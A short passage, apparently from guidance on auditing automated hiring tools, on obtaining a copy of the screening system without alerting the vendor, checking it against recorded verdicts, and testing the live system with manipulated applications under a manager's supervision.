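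If asking for consent alerts the vendor to the audit, the vendor can prepare for it. Where the contract allows, the auditor can ask the employer for the copy without telling the vendor the date or the cues. The auditor should also run some ordinary past applications through the copy and compare the results with the recorded verdicts. If the two differ by more than repeated runs of the copy differ from each other, the copy is not the system that judged the applicants. If they match, the auditor can be fairly confident about the automated part, but will still know little about what recruiters do with its verdicts. To find out, the employer could let the auditor submit a few manipulated applications to the live system, with a manager ready to remove them before anyone loses an interview because of them.
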